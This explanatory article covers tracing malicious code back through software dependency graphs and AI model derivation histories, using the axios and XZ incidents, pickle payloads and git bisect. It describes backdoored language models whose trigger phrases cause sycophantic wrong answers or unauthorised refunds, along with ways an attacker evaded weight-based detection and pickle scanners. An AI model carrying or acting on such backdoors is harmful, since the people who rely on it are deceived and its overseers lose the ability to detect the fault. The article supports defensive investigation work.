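# Tracing the Origin of Malicious Code Through Software Dependencies and Model Derivation

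## Origins, carriers and derivation histories

Tracing the origin of malicious code means finding where it first entered a chain of reused software or AI models. Programmers build most applications from packages that other people wrote, and those packages depend on further packages. Developers similarly make new AI models by retraining, combining or compressing existing ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models on the public site Hugging Face. A harmful addition anywhere in such a chain can appear many steps later in the product of a company that has never heard of the project where it began.

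Suppose a parcel company discovers two problems. Its delivery app contains a routine that copies customers' passwords to an unknown server. Its customer-service chatbot, a language model that the company fine-tuned (trained further) on its own examples, approves any refund if the customer's message contains a certain odd phrase. Nobody at the company wrote the routine or taught the model the phrase. The app uses about three hundred open-source packages. The company downloaded the chatbot's original model from a public hub, and a stranger had made that model by merging two older ones. The company wants to know where each problem came from.

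The part of the story about passwords has close real-life counterparts. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that in November 2026 attackers took over an official Microsoft package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and in roughly half an hour released two versions containing login-stealing malware.

The same terms apply to both of the company's problems. An *artefact* is anything that people can derive from something else and pass on: a commit (one saved change to source code), a package version, a binary (a compiled program), a dataset or a model. A *derivation graph* shows each artefact as a point, with an arrow from each *parent* to every *child* made directly from it. An artefact's *ancestors* are any number of arrows back from it, and its *descendants* are any number forward. A *carrier* is any artefact that contains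 the malicious part, whether or not that part first entered there. The *origin* is the earliest carrier, or the step that produced it. A *test* is one check of whether a given artefact is a carrier, and the *candidate set* consists of the artefacts that could still be the origin, given what the investigator knows.

For the password routine, the candidate set starts as the app, every package inside it, and all earlier versions of both. If the company then finds the routine in version 3.4 of a networking library, the search narrows to that version and its ancestors. If version 3.3 and everything else that went into 3.4 turn out to be clean, the search ends at 3.4. *Theoretical analysis of git bisect* (2023), a mathematical study of a search tool for software histories, gives the same stopping rule: a faulty artefact whose parents are all clean introduced the fault.

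### How one artefact comes from another

The simplest link in software is the new version, which maintainers make by changing the last release and publishing the result. A dependency is a package that another package needs in order to work, and an installer usually fetches it automatically. Ecma's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), a standard format for listing what a product contains, distinguishes direct dependencies, which the product itself references, from transitive ones, which are dependencies of dependencies. In a derivation graph, the arrow points from a dependency to the package that uses it, because malicious code travels in that direction. Many other diagrams reverse the arrow. A copy duplicates existing code under another name or in another project. A build turns source code into the program that people run, and that program's parents include the compiler and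 build scripts as well as the source code.

An attack in March 2026 on axios, a JavaScript library for web requests with over 100 million downloads a week, involved several of these links at once. Tafani-Dereeper (2026), in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, compared the malicious release, 1.14.1, with the one before it and found identical source code. The attacker had added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, a copy of the legitimate package crypto-js with an extra script that npm, the standard JavaScript installer, runs automatically. The script fetched a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. Crypto-js was a clean parent, and plain-crypto-js was a carrier the attacker derived from it. Axios 1.14.1 was a carrier only through its dependency, so a search of its own code would not have found the trojan.

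Tafani-Dereeper found the added script in version 4.2.1 of plain-crypto-js, but the attacker had published an earlier version the day before, according to the axios maintainers' timeline, which Solar Designer (2026) relayed in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*. Until somebody inspects that earlier version, it also belongs in the candidate set for the exact origin.

A model can be derived from other models in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model and changes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An adapter adds a small set of trained weights without changing the existing ones, and works properly only with the exact model it was trained on. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, with no further training. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so the model uses less memory and runs faster. Distillation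 trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", so the student can pick up the teacher's behaviour without copying any of its weights.

Hugging Face lets people who upload a model declare its parents. Its *Model Cards* documentation lists four relations (finetune, adapter, quantized and merge), and a merge can have several parents. Distillation is not among them, so a model card has no standard place to name a teacher model.

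A *merge* is any derivation with two or more parents, in software as well as in models. Software merges are common, since programmers routinely join two lines of development and an ordinary application has hundreds of dependencies. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it describes software builds as single-parent derivations that form a tree, and AI derivations as multi-parent. Its other contrast, about reproducibility, holds up better. Someone who doubts a build can often repeat it from the same inputs and compare the results bit for bit, whereas two runs of the same training procedure produce different weights.

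### Where it entered, where it went and who did it

Investigators of an incident usually need to find out where the malicious code entered, what else it affects, and who put it there. An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. Tracing the code's origin shows only where it entered.

Forward tracing follows the arrows from a known carrier to its descendants to find what else is affected. Some 174,000 npm packages depend on axios, but whether a project became a carrier depended on which release it installed and when. Most projects specify a range of versions rather than an exact one, and the installer picks the newest release that fits. By Tafani-Dereeper's account, the malicious releases were available for about three hours. During that time, a project whose range ran from 1.13.6 up to 2.0.0 could have received 1.14.1, while one whose range stopped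 short of 1.14.0 could not.

Tracing a harmful artefact's descendants can be even harder for datasets and models. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a dataset of about five billion captioned images, contained more than a thousand items of child sexual abuse material. Developers had already trained Stable Diffusion and other image generators on it. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the data where feasible, but investigators could not list the dataset's descendants. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate the withdrawals, because no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it.

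Attribution, the question of who did it, requires a different kind of evidence. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the axios attack to a group that Google tracks as UNC1069. The attribution is based on the trojan's resemblance to the group's earlier malware, including an uncommon identifying string in its web traffic, and on connections between the attacker's server and a VPN node that the group had used before. A complete derivation graph of axios would have contained none of this evidence. It might even have pointed to the lead maintainer, who was the first victim, because the npm registry listed the maintainer's account as the publisher of version 1.14.1. According to the account that Solar Designer relayed, the attackers posed as a company founder, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace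 and then to a video meeting, and got them to install a supposedly missing component that was really a trojan. This explains how the attackers gained the ability to publish, which is a separate question from where in the graph the code entered.

Investigators can trace malicious code to its origin without learning who was responsible. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, a widely used compression package. Those facts are enough to decide which releases to remove, but the public record still does not establish the account holder's real identity, as the online outlet btw.media notes in its chronology.

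### Code in the file and behaviour in the weights

"Malicious code" in a model can mean two things. One is ordinary executable code packed into the model file. Many models come in a Python format called pickle, and loading a pickle file runs a sequence of instructions that can include operating system commands. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle models in about 45% of the popular Hugging Face repositories they surveyed. Malicious pickle models on the site have stolen credentials or opened remote connections as soon as somebody loaded them.

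An analyst can find this kind of code by inspecting the file, because the file contains the instructions. Automatic scanners can miss it, since most look for a fixed list of forbidden functions. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past leading scanners, one by using functions missing from the lists and the other by calling forbidden functions indirectly. Hugging Face's scanner also gave an apparent false alarm, warning about a popular language-tagging model that the team judged harmless after going through its operations by hand.

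The other meaning is behaviour stored in the weights, like the parcel company's refund phrase. This is a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the *trigger*, is present. (Security engineers also use the word for hidden access in ordinary software, as with XZ Utils.) The behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers acting together, not from a line of code that someone could find. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore class models among the artefacts whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone.

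SafeTensors is a safer file format that holds only weight values. Converting a pickle model to SafeTensors therefore leaves any executable payload in the old file but copies any backdoor in the weights to the new one.

How an investigator can look for a backdoor depends on their access to the model. *White-box* access means seeing the weights, *grey-box* access means seeing only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs, and *black-box* access means seeing only the outputs. With black-box access, a test reveals a backdoor only if the tester happens to include the trigger. White-box access should make backdoors easier to find, and two results from November 2026 show that it sometimes does for small models.

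*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies models that answer simple questions correctly unless the prompt begins with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method subtracts a trusted parent's weights from the suspect model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word), and ranks the tokens by how much they stand out compared with a handful of clean fine-tunes of the same parent. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two small models. But an attacker who trained the model to keep this measurement low escaped detection without weakening the backdoor.

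Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a script to condense the change in a model's weights into one page of text and asked a large language model (LLM) to judge it. The LLM flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes, 7 of 320 clean ones, and none of 48 adapters. It did somewhat better on the full fine-tunes, and far better on the adapters, when the page instead came from running the suspect model on six example tasks.

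Both methods are of limited use for tracing because they compare a model with a parent that the investigator already trusts. They examine the change between parent and child, so a backdoor that was already in the parent would largely cancel out in the subtraction. The parcel company could use such a method to check whether its own fine-tuning introduced the refund phrase, but a negative result would not show that the model it downloaded was clean.

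### What tracing depends on

Whatever the artefact, a search for the origin needs three things to hold.

The first is a known history. If a link is missing from the graph, the true origin may lie outside the candidate set, and testing the candidates will not find it. *Recorded provenance* consists of links that someone declared, logged or signed. An *attestation* is a signed statement of how, where and from what an artefact was produced. *Inferred provenance* consists of links that an investigator works out afterwards from the artefacts themselves. CycloneDX's *Pedigree* guide, which accompanies the standard that Ecma adopted, provides fields for a component's ancestors, descendants and "variants". According to documentation for a related tool on MetaCPAN, an archive of Perl software, the variants field is for cases where two components may contain nearly identical code but nobody knows whether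 one came from the other or both came from a common ancestor. A graph can show that such components are related, but not the direction of the link. Records can also disappear during the clean-up. When npm removed axios 1.14.1, most of that version's public metadata was lost too, including the publisher details that had shown the account takeover.

The second condition is *inheritance*, which means that anything derived from a carrier is also a carrier. Inheritance makes a search quick because one clean result also clears all of that artefact's ancestors. If a derivation step removed the malicious part, however, a clean descendant will wrongly clear the artefact where that part entered. *Theoretical analysis of git bisect* makes the stronger assumption that an artefact is faulty if *and only if* it is the one where the fault entered or descends from it. The "only if" rules out a second, independent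 entry. An attacker who plants the same code in two unrelated places breaks that assumption, and a search that stops at the first origin it finds will miss the other.

The third is a reliable test, because missing a carrier or flagging a clean artefact can misdirect the rest of the search. The axios attacker seems to have planned to evade detection. After running, the malicious script deleted itself and replaced the package's description file with a clean copy, so anyone who looked in the installed folder afterwards saw no sign of it. With tests on models, false alarms also add up as more models are checked. Bulut measured a false-alarm rate of about 2%, so checking a hundred clean models would produce two false alarms on average. The same test missed 15% of the backdoored full fine-tunes.

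Unlike Bulut's reviewer, the parcel company already knows the trigger phrase, so it can test the phrase on the downloaded model and on the two older models it was derived from. If one of them misbehaves, that is strong evidence that it contains the backdoor. Normal behavior is harder to interpret, because a model that was never trained to handle refunds might contain the backdoor but have no refund to approve.

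## How branching and merging change the number of possible origins

The parcel company's chatbot has four models in its known history: the chatbot itself, the model the company downloaded, and the two older models that a stranger merged to make the downloaded one. Leaving training data aside, if the two older models were not derived from others, the refund phrase entered at one of these four. In general, when an investigator has one carrier and knows its full history, the candidate set is the carrier and all its ancestors. Its size depends on how many generations there are and how many parents each artefact has.

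The number of possible origins does not depend on how widely an ancestor has spread. If ten thousand other companies fine-tuned the same downloaded model, their models are the chatbot's siblings. Some may also contain the backdoor, but the chatbot cannot have inherited it from them, because no arrow runs from a sibling to the chatbot. The chatbot's own descendants are ruled out for the same reason. Siblings can still provide evidence about which ancestor is responsible.

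Some real families branch on this scale. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) mapped the parents that uploaders had declared for models on Hugging Face in June 2025. They found 32,497 models made directly from the small language model Qwen1.5-0.5B, which had no declared parent. A backdoor in Qwen1.5-0.5B could therefore have reached tens of thousands of models. But if someone finds a backdoor in one ordinary fine-tune of Qwen1.5-0.5B, there are only two possible origins, the fine-tune and Qwen1.5-0.5B itself.

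Merging enlarges the set of possible origins. Each extra parent adds itself and its ancestors, except for any already in the set. Suppose a merged model has two parents, each with nine ancestors. If the parents have no ancestors in common, there are 21 possible origins: the merged model, its two parents and eighteen ancestors. If the parents share seven ancestors, there are only 14. Shared ancestors are common because people usually merge models that descend from the same base model, since the weights of such models are aligned well enough to average.

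### Candidates and paths

Over several generations, the number of possible origins grows much faster when ancestors are unshared than when they are shared. The table below compares three made-up histories. In the first, every artefact has one parent. In the second, each earlier generation contains only two artefacts, and both are parents of everything in the next generation. In the third, every artefact has two parents that it shares with nothing else. A path is one route along the arrows from the oldest generation to the carrier.

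| History | Candidates after 6 generations | Paths after 6 generations | Candidates after 20 generations | Paths after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parent each | 7 | 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Two shared parents each | 13 | 64 | 41 | 1,048,576 |
| Two unshared parents each | 127 | 64 | 2,097,151 | 1,048,576 |

After *g* generations, the first history has *g* + 1 candidates, the second has 2*g* + 1 and the third has 2^(*g*+1) − 1. The second and third histories, which have two parents, both have 2^*g* paths. After six generations, each has 64 paths, but the second has 13 candidates and the third has 127, so the number of paths is a poor guide to how many artefacts an investigator might have to consider.

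The number of paths overstates the number of possible origins because the same artefact can lie on thousands of paths. A check that shows the artefact is clean rules it out on all of them. Paths do matter for working out which route the malicious part took to the carrier, which is important when some derivation steps might have removed that part.

In practice, the number of distinct ancestors cannot keep doubling for long. After 20 generations, the oldest generation alone would need 1,048,576 different artefacts, but Chen and colleagues found only 566,022 models on Hugging Face with any declared relative. Deep histories with many merges must reuse ancestors, so they have far fewer candidate origins than paths.

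All of this assumes that the investigator knows the direction of each link. If the records show only that artefacts are related, any relative might be an ancestor, so siblings, cousins and descendants all become candidates. *HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) describes a graph of 402,654 models and datasets from Hugging Face. If the direction of the links is ignored, 247,244 of these (61.4%) form a single connected group. A fine-tuned model in that group might have two or three candidates when the directions are known and about 247,000 when they are not. Upload dates would rule out many of those, but a very large number could remain.

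*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* suggests that, as merging becomes more popular, nearly all models on the site could become connected in this way. This would make the search much harder for an investigator who had to start from the whole connected group, but it would make little difference to one who knew the model's history, since a model doesn't descend from every model it is connected to.

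### How large model histories are

Chen and colleagues collected the model cards of 1,817,398 models and counted 1,008,871 "chains" among the 566,022 with a declared relative. A chain runs from a model with no declared parent, through successive derivations, to a model with no declared child. The average chain length is 6, and the longest chain has 40 steps.

The million chains are paths that can overlap, so they are not a million separate histories to search. If every model had at most one parent, there would be exactly one chain for each model that has a parent but no children. The published figures imply 516,374 such models (the 566,022 with relatives minus the 49,648 that served as a parent). The other 492,000 or so chains exist only because some models have several parents. Merges make up 2.4% of derived models, but merging is the most common step in 48.5% of chains.

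The same effect distorts the average chain length. A deep model with many merges in its history appears at the end of many chains and is counted many times, while a simple fine-tune is counted once. Chen and colleagues take the chain lengths to mean that most models belong to a long sequence of derivations, but their figures for the largest families suggest otherwise. The four largest families contain about 119,000 models, and over 99% of these were derived directly from the root model. These direct derivatives make up more than a fifth of all derived models on the site.

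The longest chain begins with Cohere's Command R model and ends with command-r-1-layer. Rahman and colleagues traced command-r-1-layer back to 40 upstream artefacts, so it has 41 candidates. A single merge can produce more. Chen and colleagues found a text-generation model, BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, with 65 declared parents, which gives at least 66 candidates without counting the parents' own ancestors. Rahman and colleagues also ranked models by number of ancestors, and the highest count in their ranking is 40, even though they collected their data only five days after Chen and colleagues. The ranking seems to have left out merges, so it is not a good guide to the largest candidate sets.

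A model whose name suggests it is a compressed copy of BAHAMUTH also has 65 declared parents. Quantising a model requires only one parent, in this case the merged model BAHAMUTH. The list was most likely copied from BAHAMUTH's model card. If so, the copy's declared history omits BAHAMUTH, and an investigator who relied on that history would check the 65 grandparents but miss the parent. Another merged model and its apparent repackaging show the same pattern, with 36 declared parents each.

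Chen and colleagues give 540,838 as both the number of derived models and the number of parent–child relations, but the two totals cannot be equal. Every derived model has at least one parent, and 12,799 of them are merges, which the paper defines as having at least two, so there should be at least 553,637 relations. The figure matches the number of derived models, which is the 566,022 models with relatives minus the 25,184 at the root of a family. The paper probably reused it for the relations by mistake. The discrepancy is only a few per cent, but the uncounted relations all link models to extra parents, which enlarge candidate sets. Counting undeclared parents, which are common, would raise the total further.

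Families without merges are much easier to search, even when they are large. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* describes one that began with IBM's Granite 3.1 language model and grew to 147 models. IBM's model had eighteen children, five fine-tunes and the rest quantised copies, and only two of the eighteen had children. The family spans five generations and no model in it has more than one parent, so the candidate set for any member contains about five models at most, however many fine-tunes people add alongside it.

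### How large software histories are

An ordinary software project has many parents from the start. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, examined 50 popular projects in each of ten package collections. The JavaScript projects, from npm, averaged 30.9 direct dependencies and 52.8 transitive ones. The Java projects, from Maven Central, averaged only 5.4 direct dependencies but 74.9 transitive ones. In one Java example, a developer listed eight packages and the installer resolved them to 127.

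For tracing, the total number of packages a project depends on matters more than Arafat's main measure, the ratio of transitive to direct dependencies. The ratio averages 24.7 for Java and 4.3 for JavaScript, but the totals are almost the same, at about 80 packages for a Java project and 84 for a JavaScript one. Projects in CocoaPods, which serves Apple's platforms, averaged only 1.2 packages because Apple's own system libraries provide much of the functionality they need.

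AI systems also run on a lot of ordinary software. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative set of 48 open-source projects for collecting data, training models and running them. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The true total is higher, because the researchers did not trace the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components or count software needed only at runtime, such as graphics drivers.

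Earlier versions of a package are also ancestors of its later ones. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain*, a security company's annual survey, reports that npm had 5.59 million packages and 65.56 million releases by the end of 2025, or nearly twelve releases per package. At that rate, the 84 packages in Arafat's average JavaScript project would have about a thousand releases. The real number of possible origins could be higher, since popular packages have probably had more releases than most, or lower, since releases newer than the installed one are not its ancestors.

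Releases are also accumulating faster than packages. *Original Sin of npm* (2026), a study of how vulnerabilities spread through JavaScript dependencies, used a September 2023 snapshot with 3.95 million packages and 36.4 million versions. Sonatype's figures are about 40% higher for packages and 80% higher for releases, though the two sources may count differently. Some of the growth came from self-replicating malware, which Sonatype reports added 171,740 malicious packages to npm within a few months, equivalent to more than a fifth of all the packages added in 2025. The candidate set is still much smaller than the registry for an investigator who knows which packages a project installed, because the millions of others can be ignored.

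### Do software builds have only one parent?

These figures are evidence against Cesarano and Monperrus's view that a software build has a single parent, as are two descriptions in their own paper. In the same passage, they list source files, compiler version, build settings and dependency versions as inputs to a single binary. Elsewhere, they say that a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, combines several upstream images and packages from different collections and has no single list of its contents.

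*Software Supply Chain Smells* (Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues, 2026), which Monperrus also co-authored, defines an application's supply chain as including the supply chains of all its dependencies. That definition describes a graph with many parents, even without counting merges in version control. The single-parent description fits one common case, in which each release of a package follows the last, but it leaves out everything else that went into the release.

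Chen and colleagues found that 97.6% of the derived models they counted were fine-tunes or quantised copies, which normally have one parent model. But a model can have many more parents if its training datasets are counted too. Rahman and colleagues found one fine-tuned model linked to 116 datasets. Counted this way, histories with many parents are normal for models as well as software.

Cesarano and Monperrus contrast repeatable builds with unrepeatable training, and this difference affects the number of candidate origins. If an independent builder reproduces the published binary exactly, the original builder added nothing, and only the inputs remain as candidates. Those inputs include the compiler, since a compromised compiler would produce the same malicious result both times. If a normally repeatable build gives a different result, the build itself becomes a candidate.

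Repeating a training run does not narrow the search in this way. Graphics processors finish their work in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. These small differences accumulate over millions of training steps. A repeat will fail to match the original run whether or not the original was compromised, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

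Some steps in making a model are repeatable, however. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking steps such as data preparation, file conversion and quantisation the way people check software builds, which would leave only the training to other methods. Merging by averaging weights is also arithmetic, so an investigator who has the parents and the exact recipe should usually be able to repeat it. Although a merge may add many possible origins, repeating it makes it fairly easy to tell whether the person who did the merging added anything.

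### False links and dependence explosion

The counts so far assume that every arrow in the graph is real, but people who investigate computer break-ins often work with graphs in which many arrows are not. They build these graphs from the audit log, an operating system's record of which programs read or wrote which files and opened which network connections. *ProGQL* (2025), a system for searching these logs, turns them into a graph whose points are programs, files and connections and whose arrows show the direction in which data moved. An investigator starts from a suspicious event and searches backwards for everything that might have led to it.

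The log usually doesn't record what happened inside a program, so the software that builds the graph has to guess how data moved through it. *SPARSE* (2024), another investigation system, gives the usual rule, which links two events if the first one's destination is the second one's source and the first happened earlier. If a program reads a file at 9:00 and writes another at 9:05, the rule makes the second file depend on the first. The link shows only that data could have passed from the first file to the second.

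The rule works well enough for a program that reads one file, writes another and exits, but it fails badly for programs that run all day. Each input to such a program counts as a cause of every later output, according to *HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks on company networks. Researchers call this *dependence explosion* or *dependency explosion*.

Suppose the parcel company has a build server that runs as one continuous program. It compiles 50 programs a day and reads four new files for each, so there are 200 real links between files and programs. Under the timing rule, the first program is linked to four files, the second to eight and the fiftieth to all 200, for a total of 5,100 links. If malware turns up in the fiftieth program, the investigator has 200 candidate files, although only four of them went into it.

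Finer records solve this. If the server marks where each job begins and ends, the investigator can treat the 50 jobs as separate programs, and the candidate set for the last one falls from 200 files to four. This is called execution partitioning. *HADES* similarly divides activity by login session, at a larger scale, which also reduces false links between machines. Another method, taint analysis, labels data and follows it through the program as it runs. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), a survey, notes that timing-based links produce more false dependencies than taint analysis.

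These graphs contain far more than people can use. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that a graph can have over a million arrows, while technical managers in one survey wanted about 10 to 100. *SherAgent* (2026) compared existing investigation systems and found that their final results still included many irrelevant points. Using a large language model directly did not solve the problem, because the excess material led the model to miss critical events or follow the wrong branch.

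Software dependencies can produce false links in the same way. A record that an app "uses axios" makes every axios release a possible ancestor, including the malicious 1.14.1. A lockfile, which lists the exact versions an installer chose, might show that the app has only ever contained 1.13.6. That would rule out the malicious release and the fake dependency it brought in.

Deleting a real link can lose the origin, while keeping a false one only wastes time. Tools that cannot track data inside a program therefore tend to treat everything it read as potentially relevant.

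*Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007), a theoretical paper about databases, offers a stricter standard under which part of an output depends on part of an input if changing that input might change the output. An average in a database report, for example, depends only on the entries that determine it. This standard can remove many false links from ordinary data processing but very few from model training, where changing a single example can slightly alter almost every weight. Even a perfect log of a training run would therefore leave nearly all of the training data in the candidate set.

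## Finding the origin by testing versions in a known history

Where inheritance holds, a dozen or so well-chosen tests can find the origin among thousands of candidates, because one result can settle the status of hundreds of unexamined artefacts. Programmers already search for accidental bugs this way. Their best-known tool is git bisect, a command in the version-control system git. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) looked into its history in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* and concluded that Linus Torvalds probably invented the technique in 2005.

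*Theoretical analysis of git bisect* formalises the task as the Regression Search Problem. The investigator starts with one known carrier and a derivation graph, which is directed and acyclic, so no artefact can be its own ancestor. The problem assumes inheritance and a single origin. The goal is to identify that origin with the fewest tests in the worst case, because a single test can take a full day for a project the size of the Linux kernel.

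### How git bisect chooses what to test

Suppose the parcel company has traced the password routine to version 3.4 of its networking library, and ten commits went into that version. Commits 1, 2 and 3 came one after another. Two programmers then worked in parallel from commit 3. One made commits 4, 5 and 6, and the other made 7 and 8. Commit 9 merged 6 with 8, and commit 10 became version 3.4.

For each commit, git bisect counts the commit and its ancestors. If the commit is a carrier, only this group remains as candidates, and if it is clean, only the other commits remain. The commit's score is the size of the smaller group, which is the minimum number of candidates that testing the commit will eliminate.

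| Commit | Candidates left if it is a carrier | Candidates left if it is clean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 (known carrier) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Commits 5 and 8 have the highest score, so git bisect can start with either. Suppose it starts with 5 and that commit is clean. Commits 1 to 4 are then clean too. Git bisect recalculates the scores for the five remaining commits, and commit 8 now scores highest. The second test finds the routine in commit 8, so the origin is either 7 or 8. The third test finds the routine in commit 7. Its only parent, commit 3, is clean, so commit 7 is the origin. If the routine had entered at a different commit, the search would have taken at most four tests.

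### The fewest and the most tests

With *n* candidates, every method needs at least log₂(*n*) tests, rounded up, in the worst case. Each test has two possible answers, so *k* tests can produce at most 2^*k* sequences of answers, and no two candidates can share a sequence. *n* − 1 tests are always enough, because the investigator can test every candidate except the known carrier.

A linear history needs only the minimum number of tests, because testing the middle version always rules out half of the candidates. The maximum applies when a carrier was made directly from *n* − 1 unrelated parents. A clean result then clears only the parent tested, so the investigator must test every parent to show that the carrier itself introduced the malicious part.

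The number of tests needed to find the origin depends heavily on how the candidates are connected. Cesarano and Monperrus found 11,508 transitive packages beneath the 48 AI projects they studied. If that many candidates formed a straight line, 14 tests would be enough. If one were a carrier and the rest were its parents, unrelated to one another, the search could take 11,507 tests. Real dependency graphs fall between these extremes.

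Testing artefacts in batches can close much of this gap. Lu, Wang and Tao (2025), in *Interactive Graph Search Made Simple*, study the same kind of search with the arrows reversed, mostly for labelling images. In one version, each test covers a batch and shows only whether it contains at least one carrier. An investigator could install a hundred packages on an isolated machine and watch for a connection to the attacker's server. If a batch can hold as many artefacts as the largest number of parents any artefact has, the number of tests again grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With no limit on batch size, even the 11,507 unrelated parents need only 14 tests, because each batch can contain half of the remaining candidates. This works as long as the packages don't interfere with one another. It is less useful for models, because each model in a batch would still need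 its own prompts.

An investigator with many machines can also run tests in parallel. On a straight line of 11,508 candidates, 22 machines would finish in three rounds instead of 14, because each round divides the candidates into 23 groups. They would run 66 tests, so this saves time but not computing power. With 11,507 unrelated parents, the same machines could need 524 rounds.

### What merges do to git bisect

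Carmo, Donadelli, Kohayakawa and Laber proved that finding the best order of tests, known as the Regression Search Problem, is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves it quickly for every graph. There are fast algorithms for histories in which no artefact has more than one child. Git bisect avoids the problem by planning only one test ahead, so it can miss a better order.

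If no commit has more than two parents, this shortcut adds few tests. In any such history, some commit has between roughly one third and two thirds of the candidates as ancestors. Starting at the known carrier and repeatedly moving to the parent with more ancestors will reach one. Each move keeps at least about half of the ancestors, so the count can't drop from above two thirds of the candidates to below one third. Testing that commit removes at least about a third of the candidates, whichever result it gives. Git bisect therefore needs at most about 1.71 times log₂(*n*) tests, or 23 tests for 11,508 commits.

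*Theoretical analysis of git bisect* also introduces a variant called golden bisect, which lowers the factor to about 1.44, plus one test, giving a limit of 20 tests for 11,508 commits. Golden bisect works like git bisect if some commit's score is at least 38.2% of the number of candidates. Otherwise, it considers only the commits at which the ancestor count first reaches half of the candidates, along with their parents. If one of these commits splits the candidates poorly, the next test splits them well. In one 21-commit history, golden bisect needs at most five tests and git bisect six, but in a 49-commit history, golden bisect needs one more than git bisect.

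Neither guarantee holds when many lines merge at once. In one constructed history of 254 commits, the best strategy needs eight tests and git bisect may need 127. Half of the commits are a large merge and its 126 parents. The other half form a line, and each commit on the line also merges in one commit from the first half. Testing along the line halves the candidates every time. But git bisect starts with the merge, which splits the candidates exactly in half, and if the merge is a carrier, it must test the 126 parents one by one. In larger histories of this kind, each additional test the best strategy needs roughly doubles the number git bisect may need.

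Such merges are rare in git, where experienced users advise against them, although the Linux kernel's history reportedly includes one that joined 66 branches. In package graphs, artefacts often have far more than two parents. Arafat's average JavaScript project, for example, has about 31 direct dependencies. With up to 31 parents per artefact, the guaranteed factor rises from 1.71 to about 22. For the 84 packages of an average project, that factor would allow more tests than checking every package, so the guarantee is worthless there. Git bisect may still do well on many dependency graphs, but an investigator can't count on it.

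### Combining evidence from several artefacts

An investigator who has more than one carrier may be able to shrink the candidate set without running more tests. If the two older models behind the parcel company's chatbot are called Alder and Birch, the candidates for the origin of the refund phrase are the chatbot, the downloaded model, Alder and Birch. A second company might then find the same phrase in its own chatbot, which it fine-tuned from a merge of Birch and a third model, Cedar. If the phrase has one origin, that origin must be an ancestor of both chatbots (counting each artefact among its own ancestors, as git bisect does), and Birch is the only candidate that meets this condition.

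Clean artefacts narrow the set from the other side by clearing their ancestors. Writing A(*x*) for *x* and all its ancestors, the full rule is:

candidates = (the intersection of A(*x*) over all known carriers) minus (the union of A(*y*) over all artefacts known to be clean)

If a third company had fine-tuned Alder and its model were clean, for example, that alone would rule out Alder.

The rule can identify the wrong artefact if there were two independent origins. Suppose an attacker planted the phrase in both Alder and Cedar. Both chatbots would be carriers, as before, and the intersection would again contain only Birch, even though Birch is clean. Testing Birch directly would reveal the error, since a clean result would leave no candidates.

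The single-origin assumption also affects git bisect. In the ten-commit example, finding the routine in commit 8 eliminated commit 6 without a test. If the attacker had put a second copy there, the search would still have ended at commit 7, and undoing that commit would have left the second copy in the library. A sensible precaution is to remove the origin's change from the newest version and test that version again.

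In recent attacks on npm, malicious code often entered packages independently. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) describes a study by the data company Databricks, published on 23 November 2026, of about 5,400 malicious packages. In May and again in August, one family of self-spreading malware infected more than 100 legitimate packages. Attackers mostly published through legitimate accounts, and the August wave reached its most popular targets through compromised build systems. Two infected packages might well share a popular dependency that had nothing to do with the attack, and intersecting their ancestors would wrongly implicate it.

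### When some candidates are likelier than others

Git bisect splits the candidates into two groups of roughly equal size, which makes sense if all candidates are equally likely. If they aren't, it is better to split them into groups with roughly equal total probability. Suppose one of eight versions in a line has a 50% chance of being the origin and the other seven share the remaining 50%. A test that separates that version from the others is more informative than one that splits the eight into two groups of four with unequal odds.

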